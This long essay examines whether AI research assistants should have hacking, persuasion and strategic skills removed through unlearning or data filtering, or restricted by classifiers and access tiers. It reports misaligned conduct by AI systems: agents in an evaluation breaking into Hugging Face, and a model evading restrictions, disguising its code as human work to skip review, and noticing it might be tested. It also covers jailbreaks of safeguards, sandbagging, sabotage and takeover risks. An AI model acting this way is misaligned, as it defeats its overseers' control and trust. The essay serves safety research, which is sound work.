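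Alignment research may itself require some of the hazardous skills, even if developers can remove them without damaging other abilities. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe a plan that starts with agents doing only empirical work, such as writing code, running experiments and designing evaluations. Even this work includes red teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The claim that the research requires these skills would be wrong, at least for a given kind of research, if assistants without them did that research as well as unmodified ones in blind comparisons.

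Such comparisons would need reliable judges. Bowkis and colleagues warn that automated research could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even when the agents are not scheming, because many alignment tasks are hard to supervise. An assistant without persuasion, cyber and strategic skills could make the same mistakes, and its users might trust its conclusions more because they knew it could not hack or manipulate them.

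## The case for keeping the skills and restricting their use

If research ability does bring the hazardous skills with it, developers who want a strong assistant will also have to accept a strong hacker and strategist. Some people think the skills are worth having in their own right, and that developers should control either who can use them or the AI's motives for using them. AI companies already restrict access to cyber skills. The argument for relying on good motives comes mainly from people who want AIs to give strategic advice.

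### One model in two forms

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one new model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted organisations. The two have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but Fable 5 has extra safeguards.

Those safeguards are classifiers that look for four kinds of request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, and the development of frontier language models. The cyber check has two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal signals, and it passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The system uses both verdicts to decide whether to block the conversation. In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers instead, and the app tells the user. Anthropic's launch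 announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions.

The classifiers restrict the use of a great deal of skill. In an Anthropic test of turning known Firefox crashes into working exploits, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of its attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic treats Fable 5 as no better at hacking than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers flag this kind of work consistently. In another test, which uses flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after the model had taken an average of 27 turns.

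Outsiders have been able to get past the classifiers, but with difficulty. A public contest on very similar safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks, and only two attempts succeeded on single tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute got Fable 5 to answer individual hacking questions within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack. Anthropic expects the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and plans to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public.

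Vetted users get Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. The programme had just grown from about 50 partners to roughly 200, in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. A large practical advantage of gating is that a laboratory could switch on one skill for one project without training a new model, whereas Roger's scheme needs a separate variant for each kind of job.

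One of the gates covers AI research. Anthropic worries about speeding up other developers whose models may be as dangerous as its own and who may lack similar safeguards. The classifiers therefore screen for work such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. Anthropic expects them not to affect most AI research, but an outside alignment researcher who wanted to pretrain a large model might trigger them.

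### OpenAI's access tiers

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access that the company set up for approved security workers in August 2026. Daybreak Blue gives them GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without the outside screening that applies to ordinary users. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training Sol further to refuse less often and perform better on certain tasks, such as finding unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI verifies users' identities, monitors their activity, restricts what they may use the models for and requires legal attestations.

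OpenAI measured how often each model completed requests for advanced cyber work, such as getting past a login check or chaining several exploits.

| Model and access | Advanced cyber requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier cyber model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outside screening raised Sol's rate by only half a percentage point, so Sol's own trained refusals must account for nearly all of the blocking on these requests. Many security workers had run into high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

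The gap between 1.5% and 95% is mostly a difference in willingness. Sol with Blue access refuses 98% of advanced requests, but it plainly still has the ability to hack, because it beat GPT-5.6-Cyber at writing exploits on the Chrome test when both had the standard 300 turns. GPT-5.6-Cyber's extra training did add some skill, since it was better at a different exploit-writing test and at finding severe new vulnerabilities.

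### The skill stays in the weights

Restricting a skill, unlike removing it, can be undone without retraining. If Anthropic switched off Fable 5's cyber classifiers, the model's users would immediately have the hacking skill of Mythos 5.

Anyone who stole the model's weights would get its cyber skills. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights, although it does not believe such states are making this a priority.

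### Why an adviser should be good at strategy

Companies restrict cyber skills because outsiders might abuse them. Strategic skill raises a further issue because an AI without it may give its own users bad advice. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and AI safety, suggests making AIs better at strategy.

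Dai worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build ever more capable AIs. A strategically competent AI might realise that this is too dangerous while nobody, including the AI, is good enough at alignment. It could help people arrange a pause, partly by persuading them they need one. His plan therefore uses strategy and persuasion, two of the three skills that supporters of removal want to delete.

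An assistant that was excellent at experiments but couldn't reason about strategy would not help a team avoid strategic mistakes. Suppose an alignment team asks it to make their training runs ten times cheaper, and then to help publish the method. It does both jobs well but never warns them that every competitor will use the method to train stronger models. Publishing is a large mistake, and more skill at experiments would only have led the team to make it sooner.

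Dai compares his idea with a proposal that AIs should refuse to work on making AI more capable. He thinks the AIs may not be strategically competent enough to decide to refuse, just as many human researchers carry on with such work. He also thinks a company could treat refusal as disobedience and train it away. He would rather have AIs work openly with people who want a pause.

Dai had previously put his hopes in making AIs better at philosophy. Strategy is hard to train for some of the same reasons, because reality provides little feedback and training has to depend on human judges. But he thinks it may be much easier, since people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is and developers can build on simpler planning skills. Forethought's interview with him, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, considers whether AIs' philosophical and strategic competence will lag dangerously behind their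 ability in coding, mathematics and science. Removing strategic skill from research assistants would deliberately widen that gap.

One commenter on Dai's post doubted that people lack advice, arguing that many already understand that building superintelligence now is unwise but cannot coordinate everyone else. Another expected strategic skill to rise with general ability whatever anyone did. If so, AIs will become better advisers without special effort, and developers will find strategic skill harder to remove.

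Dai's plan is for people who are fairly confident that AIs of near-human ability are aligned, and who worry about what comes afterwards. If those AIs are misaligned, better strategic skills could help them take over. The proposal to remove skills instead assumes that nobody can yet tell whether the assistant is aligned. Dai's argument is therefore weakest for the first powerful research assistants, and gets stronger as evidence of their alignment builds up.

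### Tools that advise people

Forethought, a research organisation, argues for AI tools that help people better understand their situation. Its *Design sketches* (2026) starts from the claim that humanity is heading towards advanced AI with very little idea of the path it is on, which makes serious mistakes much more likely. Forethought hopes that if people fail, it will be because the problem was too hard, not because of "unforced errors or lack of awareness".

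It sketches three tools. The first would turn an ordinary question about the future into precise questions and estimate a probability for each. The second would plan for different scenarios. A user would describe a situation and a possible action, and the system would simulate hundreds of versions, with AIs making the main actors' decisions. It would then report how often each outcome occurred and which factors decided it. The third would gather public information about an organisation or politician and suggest what incentives might explain a recent action.

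Forethought thinks basic versions of the forecasting and scenario tools are already feasible, but it expects forecasting to improve more easily. Developers can score a forecast once the answer is known and use the scores for training. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until then, so a misaligned adviser could slant its long-range scenarios for years before anyone caught it.

Forethought warns that the tools could help people scheme, and that those who could afford the most computing power might use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Its best guess is still that the tools would do more good than harm if many people had them. In a research assistant, the most worrying feature is the search for points where a small change could swing the outcome, because the same search would find the best place to sabotage a laboratory's review process.

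A laboratory could reduce this danger by keeping the strategic tool separate from the assistant that runs its experiments. Its researchers would then get strategic advice without giving the tool access to their machines. Soares's warning would still apply, since a harmful plan is dangerous even if a person carries it out.

### When the assistant is the adversary

Developers restrict access to a model to prevent misuse, so they give the fullest access to the users they trust most, who are likely to include their own researchers. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Mythos 5 extensively in their daily work before its release. If such a model were misaligned, it would have its full cyber skills where an escape would be easiest to attempt.

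In July 2026, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. Rules about which customers may use a model could not have prevented the break-in, because the agents were working in OpenAI's own evaluation.

Developers could use their classifiers to monitor the assistant as well as its users. A probe that reads internal signals might detect hacking whether a person requested it or the model started it on its own. But Anthropic built its cyber classifiers to catch misuse and jailbreaks, and success against those is limited evidence that they would catch a model trying to hide its own attack. None of Fable 5's four gates covers persuasion or strategy. One shortcoming Anthropic found in Mythos 5 as a researcher was an attempt to pass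 its code off as a human's to avoid a second review, which required no hacking.

### Relying on motive

One argument for keeping the skills is that an assistant with good motives will not misuse them, and that monitoring can catch misuse if training fails. OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It says it is prioritizing alignment training for later Daybreak models. It also advises customers to run the models in isolated environments and have an automatic reviewer check risky actions before the model takes them.

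Anthropic judges the risk of serious harm from its models' own misaligned actions to be very low, but higher than it was before Mythos Preview, which it gave to Glasswing partners in April 2026. Monitoring during early internal use of Mythos 5 found the model getting around restrictions to finish its tasks, and in at least one case parallel agents working on mathematics problems used aggressive tactics against one another over shared resources. The monitoring found no deliberate underperformance in tests and no long-running deception. However, Mythos 5 mentioned more often than earlier models that it might be in a test, which makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Anthropic also admits that it can monitor use at other organisations much less well than its own.

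Anthropic leaves these skills in place, but its confidence still comes partly from the model being bad at scheming. Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview on two tests of skills useful for evading oversight, and came close only after extra prompting or training. Making such a model a better strategist, as Dai suggests, could weaken that protection.

Dai himself sees a problem with relying on alignment training. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, he argues that a good alignment researcher needs to understand what values are, which nobody has settled. A competent AI researcher should therefore be uncertain about values, including whether it is right to serve human wishes. Training that rewards firm loyalty may then distort the AI's reasoning about values or teach it to hide its doubts. Dai sees a similar conflict with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept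 correction, because a strategically competent AI would often have to defer to people who were wrong about important matters.

A commenter suggested dividing the work among several systems. One would do philosophical research without any sense of itself as an agent, another would plan on behalf of particular people or institutions, and others would just follow instructions. The commenter was unsure whether Dai's conflict would survive this. The division would also require developers to build a capable philosopher that was not a strategist, so they would still have to separate skills.

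## Does unlearning after training erase a skill or hide it?

Unlearning is the most convenient way to remove a skill, because developers can apply it to a model they already have. Roger's plan to make variants of one model for different jobs depends on it. Unlearning methods from 2024 made models fail tests of hazardous knowledge, but later experiments recovered most of that knowledge. Methods from 2025 and 2026 do better, at least in their developers' own tests.

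### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

*The WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 3,668 four-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, experts wrote about closely related knowledge, such as techniques someone would have to learn before building a weapon.

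A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score doesn't show that a model could break into a real system, because multiple-choice security questions don't test whether it can combine what it knows into a working attack. The benchmark has no questions on persuasion or strategy.

The same researchers developed an unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations when it reads hazardous text and normal ones when it reads anything else. Training works by reducing a quantity, the loss, which here has two parts:

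$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}}$$

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \text{average over forget-set tokens } t \text{ of } \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,u \rVert^2$$

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \text{average over retain-set tokens } t \text{ of } \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t) \rVert^2$$

- $M_{\text{new}}(t)$ is the list of activations for token $t$ at one chosen layer of the model in training, and $M_{\text{old}}(t)$ is the same list in a frozen copy of the original.
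- $u$ is a random direction of length 1, which the researchers draw once and then keep fixed.
- $c$ sets how far to push the activations in that direction.
- $\alpha$ sets how much the retain set counts relative to the forget set.
- The double bars with a square give the squared distance between two lists.

The forget loss is smallest when every token of hazardous text produces the same activations, $c\,u$, regardless of its meaning, and the retain loss is smallest when ordinary text produces the same activations as before unlearning. An earlier version of the method pushed the activations for hazardous text toward those of a novice, but further tests showed that the benefit came from making them larger, in any direction. Later layers apparently cannot process activations that large.

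The forget set consisted of biology papers and passages on offensive security, and the retain set was Wikipedia text. In all three models the researchers tried, scores on the hazardous questions fell most of the way to the 25% expected from guessing. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, hardly changed overall, but they fell more in related subjects such as introductory computer security.

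| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

RMU also withstood some attempts to extract the knowledge. Simple classifiers using the model's activations picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automatic search for jailbreaks succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the unlearned version was still producing gibberish after 2,500. The researchers tried this search on only one question from each field.

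However, RMU changes weights in only three neighbouring layers, so Li and colleagues suspected that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the security part of the forget set, its score recovered. They did not consider this a failure, since a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning just before release. This reasoning applies less well to a research assistant whose developers intend to keep training it.

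The recovery could mean that fine-tuning uncovered knowledge still in the weights, or that it taught the model the same material again.

### How the relearning test works

The relearning test that Deeb and Roger (2024) introduced in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* can tell these explanations apart. It has five steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows, chosen so that learning some of them does not help anyone guess the others.
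2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Divide the facts at random into five parts, and retrain the model on four.
4. Test the model on the fifth part, which the retraining left out.
5. Retrain the original model in the same way, and divide the unlearned model's score by the original's. The result is the recovery rate.

Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 four-choice questions correctly. One laboratory erases the facts from its copy, and another only hides them. Both copies score 30%, so an ordinary test cannot distinguish them. Each laboratory then retrains its copy on 800 of the questions and tests it on the other 200. The original model still scores 80% after the same retraining.

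| | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts erased | 30% | 52 of 200 (26%) | 33% |
| Facts hidden | 30% | 152 of 200 (76%) | 95% |

The retraining data contained none of the 200 answers, so the second copy must have had them before it was retrained. The first copy's recovery rate is well above zero only because guessing gets about a quarter of the questions right.

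Deeb and Roger also give a formal definition of complete removal. They use the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been the other year, the weights after unlearning should be no different, apart from the usual randomness of training. In symbols:

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

Here $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ is the set of weights before unlearning, $U$ is the unlearning procedure, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so accuracy on the held-out facts serves as an estimate.

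### What the test found

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, an openly available model, on four sets of facts. The model had learned three of them in pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a reduced version of WMDP. For the fourth, they invented names and birthdays and taught them to the model by fine-tuning.

They compared RMU with two other methods. Gradient difference trains the model to make the correct text in the forget set less likely, while training normally on the retain set. The other method trains the model on wrong answers, a simple form of Roger's idea of planting fabricated vulnerabilities. They chose settings that reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%.

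For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. In the example above, that would mean a score of at least 70% after retraining. On the historical dates, Deeb and Roger made RMU more aggressive until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, but retraining still recovered much of the information RMU was meant to remove. They also retrained an unlearned Zephyr model released by RMU's developers, and it regained most of its lost accuracy.

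For the birthdays, however, the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, which is close to what guessing would give. These figures correct the first version of the paper, in which retraining recovered the birthdays too. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and they removed the duplicates.

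Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. It seems less likely that unlearning worked because the invented birthdays are unconnected to one another, since the exact years of historical events are nearly as unconnected and unlearning failed on those. Either way, experiments that insert facts by fine-tuning and then delete them may make unlearning look better than it is. A research assistant may acquire some of its hacking skill in later training, and that part could be easier to remove, but one set of invented birthdays is weak evidence for this.

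### Pretending not to know

As Roger argued, a model would find it hard to sandbag a relearning test, because the retraining pushes it toward correct answers. To keep pretending on only the fifth part, it would have to know which questions were in that part, but the questions are divided at random.

Deeb and Roger checked that their test could detect selective hiding. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on invented birthdays, until the model got 98% right. They then applied unlearning to some of the birthdays, changing only the second half of the layers. Accuracy fell to 35% on those birthdays but was still 82% on the others. The first half had not changed, so the knowledge must still have been there, and retraining soon brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back up to 83%.

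If retraining a model on some of the unlearned facts brings back the held-out ones, the unlearning method only hid them. But the held-out facts may still be in the weights even if they don't return. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that recovering some would leave the rest hidden.

Skills are hard to test because the questions must be independent, a requirement that is difficult to meet even for facts. Deeb and Roger discarded most of WMDP's 3,260 biology and security questions to get 785 that were independent enough. They think such a set would be hard to build for an ability like coding. Persuasion would be at least as hard, since an argument that works on one person often works on another.

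Researchers can instead measure how much further training an unlearned model needs to regain a skill. This measurement is informative only if they can compare the model with one that never had the skill, which for a large model would mean paying for a second pretraining run.

### Copying the behaviour into a new network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using small models that they trained from scratch. In one pair, one model learned English and Korean and the other learned only English. In another pair, both models learned addition and subtraction, but only one also learned multiplication and division. Languages and arithmetic are skills rather than lists of facts, so these experiments are more relevant to research assistants than most work on unlearning.

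The researchers first trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text, until the two behaved almost identically. They then retrained both on Korean, and the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. But a network with random starting weights that was trained to copy the English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did.

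This suggested a way to make unlearning last. Developers often make cheaper models by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to a teacher, then distilled it into a student that started from random weights. The student learned the behavior the teacher still showed but mostly did not pick up the hidden skill. Students were much slower to relearn the skill than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as models that had never learned it.

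Distillation worked less well when the initial unlearning was poor. On arithmetic, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the wanted operations and 6.8% on the unwanted ones. With another method, which trains the model to be as uncertain as possible on the forget set, the figures were 80% and 1.3%, and the students were harder to retrain.

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. They named this procedure UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The damaged weights are:

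$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$, which is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in RMU, sets how much of the old network to discard. If $\alpha$ is 0, nothing changes, and if both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 1, the student starts from random weights. Discarding more makes the skill harder to relearn, but the repair takes more compute.

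At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60–80% of the compute. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to classify all of it. For a frontier model, though, 60–80% of a pretraining run would be an enormous amount of compute for each variant. The method is much more attractive to a developer who already plans to distil the model, because applying unlearning before distillation adds little compute.

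The results on WMDP were weaker. UNDO made Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, slower to relearn both the biology and the security material, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

Distillation can remove only the skills that the first round of unlearning has kept out of the teacher's ordinary work, because the student imitates whatever the teacher still does. If the teacher uses strategic reasoning to design experiments, the student will learn strategic reasoning too.

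### Changing what is specific to the hazard

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) offers an explanation for why earlier unlearning was so easy to reverse. When a model reads hazardous text, its activations vary strongly in some directions and weakly in others. The strongest directions carry content that ordinary text shares. For hazardous biology, they correspond to common English words and broad terms such as "virus", while details specific to the hazardous material lie in weaker directions.

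The researchers measured how much of each method's change to the weights fell in the 50 strongest directions. The share was 33–41% for four earlier unlearning methods and 34% for an attacker retraining the model. The attacker was therefore working in the same directions as those methods, which made their unlearning easy to undo. Changes in these directions also damage the model's other abilities. RepSelect put only about 6% of its change in them.

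RepSelect first trains a small temporary add-on that brings out the unwanted behaviour, so that unlearning has something to target. It then calculates the change to the weights that would make the model worse on the forget set. Before applying this change, it shrinks the part that lies in each of the 512 strongest directions, multiplying it by

$$\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}$$

where $\lambda_i$ measures the strength of direction $i$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the strength of the weakest of the 512. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest keeps a tenth of its share of the change. RepSelect applies the result in a single step and discards the add-on.

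Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five older unlearning methods on three models and five forget sets: hazardous biology, hazardous security, facts about real people, responses that encourage cruelty to animals, and sycophancy (flattering users and endorsing their views). They stopped each method when it had caused the same small amount of disruption to ordinary text. They then retrained the models on some of the unwanted material and measured the probability each model gave to unwanted answers it had not seen in retraining. In all 15 combinations of model and forget set, RepSelect lowered this probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best older method, with a median of 10 times.

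Unlearning removed facts more durably than tendencies. The figures below are the probabilities that RepSelect's models assigned to the unwanted answers, so lower is better.

| Model and forget set | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, hazardous biology | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, hazardous biology | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, cruelty to animals | 0.128 | 0.178 |
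| Qwen 3.5 9B, cruelty to animals | 0.090 | 0.183 |

On cruelty to animals, Sondej and colleagues cite a reduction of only about 13% compared with a model that had no unlearning. They argue that this per-token reduction compounds, so a 50-token answer would become about a thousand times less likely (0.87^50 is about 0.001). But that calculation applies to one exact wording, and a model can express the same tendency in many others. None of the five sets tests persuasion or strategy. Sycophancy comes closest, but it is a tendency rather than an ability like persuasion.

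Another of their tests is relevant to what an assistant might learn from its reading. With five examples of the unwanted material in the prompt, the Llama model treated with RepSelect answered 0.1% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 51.7% for the unmodified model. But an assistant that spends a week reading security papers would see far more than five examples.

A RepSelect run takes 5 to 20 minutes, and MMLU scores stayed within 1–2% of the original. Sondej and colleagues compare that run time with a median of five hours for older methods, but the five hours cover a search over 30 trial settings, or about ten minutes per trial. RepSelect saves time mostly because it needs little or no search.

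### How far to trust the newer results

The favourable results for RepSelect and UNDO come from their developers, and earlier methods have looked robust until outsiders tested them. RepNoise, for example, adds noise to a model's internal handling of harmful material to make retraining difficult. Deeb and Roger tried a wide range of training settings on a RepNoise model and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original. Sondej and colleagues designed an attack that exploits how RepSelect works. It recovered less than ordinary retraining, but they invite other researchers to devise more attacks. They also note that training on harmless text can restore what older methods removed.

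They describe distillation as effective but left it out of their comparison because it takes about as much compute as pretraining. A laboratory that wanted a separate variant for each kind of research could easily run RepSelect for each one. There is stronger evidence that distillation erases a skill, because Lee and colleagues compared their distilled models with models that had never learned it. However, that evidence comes only from models thousands of times smaller than a frontier research assistant.

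## Does leaving material out of the training data work better?

A model trained on filtered data should have no hidden skill for retraining to recover, because it never learned the skill in the first place. In experiments, filtering has withstood retraining better than most unlearning methods, but those experiments covered biology, weapons and medicine. A filtered model can also still use information it is given later.

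### How a filter works

Developers train a classifier on examples of hazardous and harmless documents, then use it to score how hazardous each document in the training data looks. They discard every document that scores above a chosen threshold and train a new model from scratch on the rest. A lower threshold catches more hazardous documents but also discards more harmless ones. If the filter misses a topic, developers have to pay for another pretraining run to fix the mistake.

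Even a filter with a small error rate can miss many documents in a large collection. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered about 410 million web documents to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their simplest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. In tests it caught about 98% of hazardous documents, and it removed 8.42% of the whole collection. If 1% of the documents were hazardous, for example, a filter with that catch rate would miss about 82,000 of them.

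| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents (4.1 million) | 4.02 million | 82,000 |
| Harmless documents (405.9 million) | 30.5 million | 375.4 million |

The model would still train on 82,000 hazardous documents, more than three times the number of papers O'Brien and colleagues later used to try to teach the subject back to their models. About seven in eight of the documents the filter removed would be harmless. A second classifier can recheck whatever the word list flags and restore many of the harmless ones, but it will also let some hazardous ones through.

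### Anthropic's experiment on weapons data

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data. They had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written set of rules classified these examples most accurately, but running it on all the pretraining data would have cost too much. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the job, was almost as accurate.

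Chen and colleagues also tried a two-step filter that combined the two classifiers. Models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the invented examples were too unlike real web documents. A classifier's test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what a model will learn from the documents the classifier lets through.

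The small classifier worked better by itself. It reduced accuracy on hazardous questions from the WMDP benchmark from 33.7% to 30.8%, which Chen and colleagues report as a 33% reduction. They measure it against the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

The filtered model got about three fewer questions right out of every hundred. Assuming the models guessed at random when they couldn't answer, the share of questions they could answer without guessing fell from about 12% to about 8%. Even the unfiltered model had so little knowledge of weapons that the experiment could not show how well filtering would work on a model that had a lot. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. Chen and colleagues left to later work whether retraining or hints in the prompt would bring the knowledge back.

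They also suggest guarding against misalignment by leaving out AI research papers that describe how a model could scheme, sabotage work or cheat on its training. Roger would exempt alignment assistants from this kind of removal.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether an attacker could undo the filtering. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied the filter applied to the data. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

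A model can score well on the WMDP biology questions without knowing the biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, which is more than Anthropic's unfiltered model scored on its weapons questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test that never showed the model the four options together and recorded which one it assigned the highest probability.

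| | No filter | Word list throughout | Word list, with a classifier rechecking in the last stage of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. They did better on multiple choice, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for such questions. The classifier in the last stage left the models' general knowledge almost intact.

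O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by retraining the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, over about 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations when it processes hazardous text, as RMU does. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models no hazardous biology. This matters for a research assistant because its developers will keep training it on harmless material.

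O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run it could easily run it for longer. They expect the shortage of good training material to be a bigger obstacle, since the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce. But a laboratory that restored a hacking skill by accident would not face this obstacle, because it would already be training its assistant on security research.

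O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering by teaching the models false biology, much as Roger proposed to plant fabricated software vulnerabilities. They trained the models on versions of the hazardous papers that a language model had rewritten with errors. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. They suspect that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better, and that errors invented separately for each document did not form a coherent false belief. An earlier, smaller experiment at Anthropic did plant false beliefs, so the idea may still work with better documents.

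Later training might also correct planted errors. Yudkowsky argues that it would, and *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments that fit his argument. After training on data that agreed with trustworthy sources and contradicted untrustworthy ones, the models came to rely more on the trustworthy sources.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Hazardous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. A filter that keeps or removes whole documents must either let the model learn from the passage or deprive it of the harmless text around it. Models can learn a surprising amount from short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from English web pages that contained occasional French phrases.

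Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for a hazardous subject, while preserving closely related knowledge of biology. One version of their method keeps medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other replaces each medical token with a blank.

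They found the medical tokens with a tool that breaks a language model's activations into recognisable features, such as "references to health and medical information". They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the mark to neighbouring tokens to cover whole phrases. The tool was too slow to run on the whole collection, so they trained a small classifier to imitate it. The classifier uses the text both before and after each token, because a word like "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security.

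For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering. The difference between the methods was much larger in the biggest models, with 1.8 billion parameters. Document filtering left the model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one thirtieth of the computing power. Blanking out tokens reduced that equivalent to less than one seven-thousandth. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and slightly lower than usual on biology.

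The gain in resistance to retraining was smaller. Restoring the largest model's performance on medical text took 13 times as many tokens after blanking as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues had found a much bigger advantage for document filtering, but they studied a narrower subject, used a different measure and compared it with different methods, so it is hard to say how durable document filtering is in general. Rathi and Radford also found that, with every method, larger models needed a smaller fraction of their original training to regain the subject. That fraction fell most steeply with RMU.

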